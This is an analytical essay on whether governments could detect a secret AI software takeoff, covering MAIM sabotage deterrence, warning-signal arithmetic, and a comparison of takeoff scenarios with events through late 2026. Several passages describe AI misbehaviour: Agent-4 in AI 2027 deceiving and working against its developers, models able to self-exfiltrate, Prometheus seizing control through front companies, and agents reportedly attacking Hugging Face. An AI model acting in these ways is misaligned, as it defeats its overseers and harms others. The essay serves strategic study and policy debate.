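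A company also controls much of what outsiders see, so it could produce several encouraging signs at once to impress investors, or suppress such signs to hide a lead. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the AI Frontiers article on observing rivals, thinks disinformation about a state's progress might be especially effective if AI helped plan it. In the example, the absence of the first signal would normally lower the probability from 5 to 2.3 percent. If the company could suppress the signal completely, its absence would leave the probability at 5 percent.

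Evidence is stronger when it comes from unrelated sources. A spy's report and an outside evaluator's test results are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two figures from the same prospectus. But using AI to search for signs could add new errors. *Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, mentions an automated military surveillance system that mistook a Chinese container ship for a secret carrier of nuclear materials.

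Whether 24 percent is enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If missing a takeoff would be k times as bad as responding to a false alarm, a government should respond once the probability exceeds

1 ÷ (k + 1)

A state that puts the probability of a takeoff at 24 percent should respond if missing one would be a little over three times as bad as responding by mistake. A request for the company's test results easily meets that standard, because a mistaken request does almost no harm. An attack on another country's data centers is much harder to justify. But Arnold points out that a state might regard a missed takeoff as a threat to its existence. If it considered a miss 20 times as bad as a mistaken attack, its threshold for attacking would be 4.8 percent, low enough that it would attack before seeing any signal.

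### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could restrain one another through the threat of attack. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing toward AI dominance would sabotage the project, for fear that the rival would either succeed or lose control of its AI. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to start such a race.

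A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning with espionage and then secretly interfering with training, for example by damaging data or making chips fail more often. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so the developer might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. If secret interference failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power systems, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

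The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, because data centers are easy to sabotage. Burying them would take several extra years. A software-only takeoff would run on existing data centers, which are mostly above ground, so it would be as exposed to sabotage as a takeoff that required building new ones.

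Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it needs to know how far along the project is. Much of the debate about the proposal therefore concerns whether states could know this.

### What a rival would have to see

Arnold thinks states would focus too much on compute, chips and data centers. He would have them also watch algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data, and cites the surprise DeepSeek caused as a reason. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), responding to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections and clearer communication. They also say that security at most labs is weak enough for a capable state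 to get in.

Hendrycks is the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers and directs the center that funds it, though the site also published Arnold's criticism. He and Khoja respond well to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but their response does less to show that MAIM would work, since a state that can't see a rival's progress doesn't know when to carry out its threat. Software-only progress makes this problem much worse, because it leaves rivals with little evidence except what they get from espionage.

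Arnold also worries about speed, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the recursion. That seems too confident if the gap is only a few months, since the middle estimate for a response is six months. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks a takeoff would probably be slow enough for China to notice, except after a sudden jump from a large algorithmic breakthrough. Software research is the most likely source of such a jump.

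Arnold also doubts that intelligence agencies could follow all the American labs developing leading models. He counts at least a dozen, many of them working at several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this directly, but they note that leading development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large, hot data centers. Arnold's objection matters less for a software takeoff, at least for now, because only about five developers have the largest stocks of chips. It would matter more if better software allowed smaller companies to do the same work.

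Finally, Arnold warns that spying can itself cause a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, even when the stakes are low. That is true, but spying on software research is riskier, because evidence of faster research would probably be in files that also describe the methods. A company that found an intruder there couldn't easily tell whether the intruder meant to measure its progress, steal its methods or damage its work.

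### Where to draw the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, raises a more basic objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that deterrence needs a red line that states can explain clearly, that rivals can monitor, and that nobody can avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden goal. MIRI doubts that automated AI research meets these conditions.

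AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could keep making small advances without giving its rivals a clear reason to act. A company trying to improve a model's coding skills can also make it better at AI research, and can improve it further after training with better scaffolding. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, while Anthropic counted none of its own research as fully autonomous, so anyone waiting for full autonomy would have had no reason to act.

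Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement would clearly justify disruption, and that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be. States could also use minor sabotage to show each other where the limits are.

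This is a better answer to the objection that the red line is unclear than to the objection that nobody can monitor it. An attack that blacked out American cities would be obvious, even if nobody knew in advance exactly what the response would be. But a lab's research could become five times as fast without the lab looking any different.

MIRI also finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But if a state needs inspections to see a rival cross the red line, its threat isn't credible enough to win them. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would start with their own spying and sabotage, and that the resulting pressure would lead them to accept inspections. That could work if the spying were good enough at the start, which is less likely when the evidence is in a few people's files.

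MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centers. Governments could monitor these far more easily, but they would delay some of AI's benefits. Such limits would work well against a build-out of computing hardware, but a ban on new chips would come too late to prevent a software takeoff if a company already had a million chips. Governments would then have to break up or restrict existing clusters, and keep lowering the permitted size as software improved.

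The effect of sabotage is also uncertain. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed American and Chinese AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts have not yet succeeded, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), even though centrifuge halls are easier to identify than a new training method. An attack on a data center would still slow a takeoff by destroying chips, but the company could keep copies of its code and models elsewhere.

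Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that even someone who finds the logic fairly strong wouldn't rely on it.

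### Whether partial visibility is worse than none

A state with incomplete information might attack a project that posed no threat. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models states deciding whether to invest in military power. If rivals can see every investment, peace holds, because the threat of preventive war deters large, rapid shifts in power. But if an investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rivals with a fait accompli. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over suspected weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

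The earlier example shows when a little information makes things worse. Suppose a government would attack if it thought the chance of a takeoff was above 20 percent. With no information, its estimate would stay at 5 percent and it would never attack. With one signal, it would attack in 125 of 1,000 quarters and be wrong in 95 of them. With two independent signals, it would attack only when both appeared, because one alone would raise its estimate to only about 12 percent. It would then attack in 27 or 28 quarters and be wrong in 9 or 10, but it would miss 32 of the 50 real takeoffs, compared with 20 when it had one signal.

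A more frightened government, with a threshold of 4 percent, would attack with no information at all because its starting estimate is already 5 percent. Watching for a single signal would make an attack less likely, since the signal would be absent in 875 of the 1,000 quarters and its absence would lower the estimate to 2.3 percent. Even weak evidence that a rival is behaving normally can therefore help prevent an attack by a government that would otherwise launch one, so partial visibility is worse than none mainly when the government would otherwise have done nothing.

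*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on the speed of AI development. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty is riskier than advanced AI itself, and that faster development could be safer if governments could follow it. She assumes they could see test scores, the scale of training and other signs of capability. A hidden software lead would deprive governments of the most useful of these signs. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because hurried developers neglect safety and security.

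In the same collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, missing a rival's takeoff would be less disastrous than many people fear, and governments would have less reason to attack on weak evidence. But Karl Mueller notes that leaders act on what they believe about AI, true or not. He adds that China's leaders might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be the priority.

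Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest level of security, because rival states need to be able to check that nothing alarming is happening inside. But weaker security would also make the models easier to steal. Inspections could provide the same reassurance with less risk of theft if both sides trusted the inspectors.

Other researchers look for ways to depend less on warning. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. A country that could withstand a surprise would have less need to detect every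 takeoff, but it would have to start preparing well before it had evidence of one.

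## What published takeoff scenarios assume about secrecy

Nobody has seen a software takeoff, so people preparing for one rely partly on imagined scenarios. Six influential scenarios appeared between 2008 and 2026. The earliest involve a small project that nobody thinks to watch. In the later ones, almost everyone knows about the company and its data centers, and foreign spies know much more, but the public still finds out about the takeoff late.

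### A small project that nobody watches

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one small AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and expected an AI that improved its own design to become far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours.

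He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron produced slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died out. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The returns to software research have a similar threshold at r = 1, and a project could cross it without any change that a passer-by would notice.

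In Yudkowsky's scenario, the project hardly needs secrecy because it uses little computing power, its early results give nobody a reason to worry, and the takeoff is over before anyone can respond.

Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations made in different places, and that innovators can rarely keep the benefits to themselves. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world. He expected AI developers to trade tools and copy one another in the same way. If he was right, a project that hid would cut itself off from many of the tools and innovations it needed to stay ahead.

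In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project goes through a takeoff alone depends on whether its head start is longer than the takeoff. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before a second one started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together, and if it lasted months or a few years, either could happen. Head starts in past races have varied widely. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the first American flew in space less than a month after the first Russian.

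Bostrom also asked whether governments would see a takeoff coming. He expected a state to nationalise any project on its territory that it thought was close to a takeoff, and to try to steal or destroy a foreign one. But in 2014 intelligence agencies didn't seem to be looking very hard for such projects. He thought they could follow the leading project fairly easily by watching the few with the most resources. Stopping all such work would be much harder, because AI research needed only a personal computer. Even so, most of the capable researchers would leave a trail of papers, degrees and conference talks. A project that was secret from the start could pose as an ordinary software company, and an agency would need experts to read its code to tell the difference.

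*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story about a secret takeoff. The Omega Team works inside a technology company, where colleagues think its members are dreamers whose goal is decades away. Its AI, Prometheus, redesigns itself several times on the first day. The team then uses it to earn money from small online jobs, running it on rented cloud computers. Later Prometheus makes films, designs products for front companies and runs news channels that shift public opinion, and by the end the team controls the world.

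The team hides Prometheus by selling its work under other names. This conceals what the AI can do but leaves a large financial trail, since new companies with few visible staff keep succeeding. The scenario depends on tax authorities, competitors and journalists accepting the cover stories throughout the takeover.

### Visible data centers and stolen algorithms

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, sets the takeoff in enormous data centers. It projects that the largest training cluster will need about 1 gigawatt around 2026, 10 around 2028 and 100 around 2030, when it would use over a fifth of US electricity production. Once AI can do AI research, a company might run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

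Nobody could hide sites of that size, and Aschenbrenner didn't assume anyone would try. The secrets in his account are the algorithms, which he thought the companies guarded so badly that they were in effect giving them to China. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to follow by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure location.

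In Aschenbrenner's account, secrecy increases as the takeoff approaches. At first, foreign spies can learn almost everything and officials pay little attention. Later, the government controls the project, and if its security works, neither the public nor China can follow its progress any longer. Aschenbrenner was arguing for that outcome as well as predicting it, so his hopes may have influenced his timetable for government action.

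### *AI 2027* month by month

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, has the most detailed plot of the six. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They described 2027 as the most likely year for such a takeoff, though their median estimates were later.

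In AI 2027, OpenBrain's hardware is publicly known but its software progress is hidden. At the end of 2025 the company has data centers with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power, and it is building more. AI 2027 measures software progress by how many times as fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms as it would without AI. This multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate throughout.

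| Date in the story | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2 | About 200 staff, some 50 officials and several Chinese spies |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council and the Defense Department; China steals Agent-2's weights | Senior American officials and the Chinese leadership |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which codes better than any human | The same small group |
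| May 2027 | The President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 | Britain and other allies still don't know |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces that it has reached human-level general AI and releases the weaker Agent-3-mini | The public and rival companies |
| August 2027 | Wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees catch the last Chinese spy | Close allies get limited access to Agent-3 |
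| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher, and staff find signs that it is working against them | OpenBrain's safety team and leaders |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower gives a memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times | Everyone |

Manuel reposted most of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum and included footnotes on who is in the inner group. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment (getting an AI to follow its developers' intentions). The 50 officials include 15 from the White House and 5 from the American AI Safety Institute. China has coerced several of the spies, for example through family members who live there.

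In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs the government even though no law requires it to. It wants to stay on good terms with the only institution that could stop it, and officials might find out anyway. OpenBrain says it is keeping Agent-2 from the public because the model is dangerous, since it could probably copy itself to other computers and survive there. But OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on research, and it can still improve the model with further training.

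### How China steals the model

In AI 2027, China's intelligence agencies collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years before stealing its model weights. They expect to steal weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China therefore has to choose between stealing Agent-1 in 2026 and waiting for a better model.

In AI 2027, China waits for Agent-2 before stealing a model. The thieves use an employee's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to transfer out, at a rate low enough not to stand out in the site's traffic. The theft takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network still detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House.

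OpenBrain then closes many of its fast connections to the outside. The footnotes estimate that stealing Agent-3, which is about 10 terabytes, would now take more than three months, an average of at most about 10 megabits a second. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main data center from outside networks.

After the theft, the White House knows that China has Agent-2, but China is still behind. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute. In August it is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. It has also just lost its last source inside OpenBrain, shortly after receiving the design of Agent-3 and plans for Agent-4.

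### How far the public falls behind

From January to July 2027, the public has no model newer than those of 2026, while OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 3 to 10. In those six months, OpenBrain therefore makes between one and a half and five years of ordinary progress that the public does not see. The public learns of Agent-4 after only about a month, but at a multiplier of 50, that month contains roughly four years of ordinary progress.

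Even the July release in AI 2027 leaves outsiders with a poor understanding of OpenBrain's capabilities. Evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before launch, and it is smaller and less capable than the model doing OpenBrain's research. Critics keep pointing to things Agent-3-mini can't do. AI 2027 also suggests that many people would dismiss accurate accounts because they sound like science fiction.

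OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the British AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as external deployment only, so America's allies stay uninformed. California's SB 53 defines deployment in nearly the same way.

American rivals have informal sources at OpenBrain, whose researchers go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. By July the other companies have models approaching OpenBrain's automated coder of January, which puts them about six months behind. They ask for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the President's support.

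In AI 2027, a whistleblower goes to the press in October mainly because of evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving the company, rather than because of how fast AI is advancing. The New York Times headline is "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns", and the article also reports test results on biological weapons, persuasion and office work. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with its executives. If Agent-4 had been trustworthy, the employee would have had much less reason to talk, and the secret might have lasted longer.

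### Plan A and a world with few secrets

The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, which it presents as a recommendation. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time because neither has to fear that the other is racing ahead.

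Plan A tries to make a hidden lead almost impossible. The two governments move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centers that each side's inspectors can visit. Monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan under which data centers that train leading models would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers could keep their work private. Inspectors could see what was happening inside the data centers, but most people would learn about it from publications.

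Publishing research can also spread risky discoveries, as happens in *AI 2040*. Researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release, and companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. American regulators are alarmed because a model that learned new skills in use could invalidate the safety tests it had passed. Any covert project would also get the discovery without having to make it. Openness about software keeps known companies from holding hidden leads, but it also helps anyone who has hidden chips.

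Some readers of the announcement wanted the opposite policy. One argued that governments should punish researchers for spreading new ideas, since an efficient enough algorithm could make even modest hardware dangerous. Kokotajlo answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that restricting the ideas to the two governments wouldn't solve the problem, because each could then run powerful AI on a few hidden chips.

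That last objection seems right, and it applies to Plan A as well, which is why the plan also slows down algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about the estimates for covert projects and remain very uncertain about them.

### The six stories compared

The table gives Yudkowsky's and Hanson's positions separately because they disagreed about almost every answer.

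| Scenario | Who knows | Compute, and whether it is visible | How far internal models run ahead | When the home government learns | When and how rivals learn | What ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One small project | Little; nothing to see | Completely; there may be no public version | Probably after the takeoff | Too late to respond | The AI's own power |
| Hanson, 2008 | Many groups | Spread through the economy | Not far | Along with everyone else | Early, through trade and copying | There is little to hide |
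| Bostrom, 2014 | Anyone from a lone researcher to a large state project | Possibly a personal computer | Depends on the speed of takeoff | Early if agencies are looking, otherwise perhaps never | Espionage | Nationalisation, theft or the takeoff itself |
| Tegmark, 2017 | The Omega Team | Rented cloud computers; looks like ordinary business | Completely; the public sees only the products | Not in time to stop it | Not in time; they see only successful new companies | Nothing before the team takes control |
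| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A few hundred researchers, later officials as well | 1 to 100 gigawatts; easily visible | Up to a decade of algorithmic progress in a year | Around 2026 or 2027 | Continuously, through spies | Nothing; the government takes the secret over |
| *AI 2027* | About 250 people and several spies | 2 gigawatts in late 2025 and 6 in 2026; visible | About six months in early 2027 | January and February 2027 | China at once, through spies; American companies through gossip and the July release | A leak to the press in October 2027 |
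| Plan A, 2026 | Almost everyone, apart from any covert project | About 98.5 percent of existing chips located; the rest may be hidden | Little, because developers publish their methods | Before the agreement | Inspections and published research | The agreement itself |

### Which assumptions do the work

In the older stories, the project can stay hidden from its home government because it needs few people and little hardware. If it needed far more hardware, it would lose most of that secrecy. A Prometheus that required a million H100-equivalents could still sell films through front companies, but its owner would be one of the few developers with that much compute.

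In the newer scenarios, secrecy depends on the government and the company cooperating. OpenBrain tells officials about Agent-2, and they keep the information from the public and from allies. If OpenBrain had said nothing, American officials would have had to learn about Agent-2 from a leak, their own counterintelligence work or the July release. The scenario doesn't show how long that would have taken, because officials are in the inner group from the beginning.

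The spies mainly affect what China knows. Without them, DeepCent would have been about half a year behind OpenBrain's best models in 2026, and might have had no reason to think the gap was about to widen. The first clear evidence would have been the release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027, so China would have learned of the takeoff at about the same time as the public and would have had no stolen model to work from.

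Speed determines whether the silence is believable. Take the earlier illustration, in which each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in any month. *AI 2027*'s writers thought events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times as fast or as slowly as in their story:

| Pace | Time from withholding Agent-2 to the leak | Chance that none of 250 people talks |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as fast | 1.8 months | 64% |
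| As in the story | 9 months | 11% |
| Five times as slow | 45 months | almost 0% |

With those numbers, the leak would come after four months on average, so OpenBrain is somewhat lucky to get nine. When the Defense Department requires security clearances, some employees who worry about AI safety lose their access or their jobs, partly because officials fear they will talk. The person who talks in October had kept both.

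The plot also wouldn't change much if the data centers stopped growing. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent to run experiments. It decides against new giant training runs and keeps improving the existing model almost continuously. Monitoring for large new runs would find little, and satellite images would show an expansion that everyone already expected.

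Agreement among the newer scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems. The same team wrote *AI 2027* and Plan A, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both used to work at OpenAI, where they may have seen the same poor security and drawn the same conclusions. They know more about AI companies than the earlier writers did, but their experience gives them less insight into what Chinese intelligence has obtained.

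### What had happened by late 2026

As far as anyone knows, no small project has outgrown the rest of the world. Anthropic, with thousands of employees and about a million H100-equivalents, has far more resources than the small project in Yudkowsky's scenario or the personal computer in Bostrom's. Bostrom's suggestion to watch the few projects with the most resources has held up better.

Hanson was largely right about copying, as the quick spread of reasoning models showed. But the near doubling of Anthropic's pace is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky expected. It happened over the course of a year, however, rather than weeks, and in a company that depends on suppliers and customers.

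Like the Omega Team in Tegmark's story, real AI companies can pay for research by selling what their AI can do. But the Omega Team concealed its connection to its products, while AI companies put their names on theirs and advertise how much of their own work AI now does.

Aschenbrenner was right that the data centers would be visible and that security would lag. The government project he predicted had not appeared by early December 2026, and private companies still ran the research.

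*AI 2027* did well on quantities that outsiders can check. It gave OpenBrain 2 gigawatts of power and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The scenario's footnotes put China's stock at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and 3 million a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025, which is close to steady growth between those two figures. In the scenario, smuggled chips make up 30 percent of what China adds in the year to mid-2026, while Epoch AI's median estimate puts them at about a third of China's whole stock.

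The pace of research also roughly matched the scenario. If algorithms normally supply half of AI progress and compute keeps growing as before, multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by m makes overall progress (1 + m)/2 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic corresponds to a multiplier of 2.8, close to the 3 that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to multipliers from 1.6 to 5, so Anthropic could be anywhere between where OpenBrain is in early 2026 and a little past where it is in March 2027.

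Real events have differed most from the story in who was told. Anthropic limited access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, about nine months before the leading company in the story holds one back, but it announced the model and explained why it was limiting access. The public later learned about Anthropic's faster research from the company, METR and a share prospectus, whereas in the story it learns of Agent-4 from a leaker. British testers examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. None of this rules out a better model that no company has mentioned, but companies volunteered much more than OpenBrain does.

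The US government also behaved differently from the one in *AI 2027*. The scenario's officials keep OpenBrain's secret and mostly let it proceed, while real officials openly restricted Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Astral Codex Ten credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". That is generous, since the scenario's government tightens security and joins OpenBrain's management but never blocks a product. The blog's author, who helped write the scenario, has a stronger case for crediting it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.

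No company had a clear lead like OpenBrain's either, at least judging by released models. With several companies close together, each could use its own experiments to learn roughly what was possible. A company whose research sped up would have good reason to suspect that its rivals' research had too.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exposed the company's internal work by attacking Hugging Face, which could raise the alarm. *AI 2027* includes no exposure of this kind before its October leak, and its Agent-4 stays inside the data center because an escape might give it away. A developer that wanted to keep a takeoff quiet would therefore have to control what its AI did as well as what its employees said.

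Plan A can't be tested yet because its agreement begins later in the decade, but in 2026 companies were still some way from the research transparency it requires. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to keep its methods from rivals. Under Plan A, the company would have had to publish those methods and rely on inspectors to find anyone who used them in secret.
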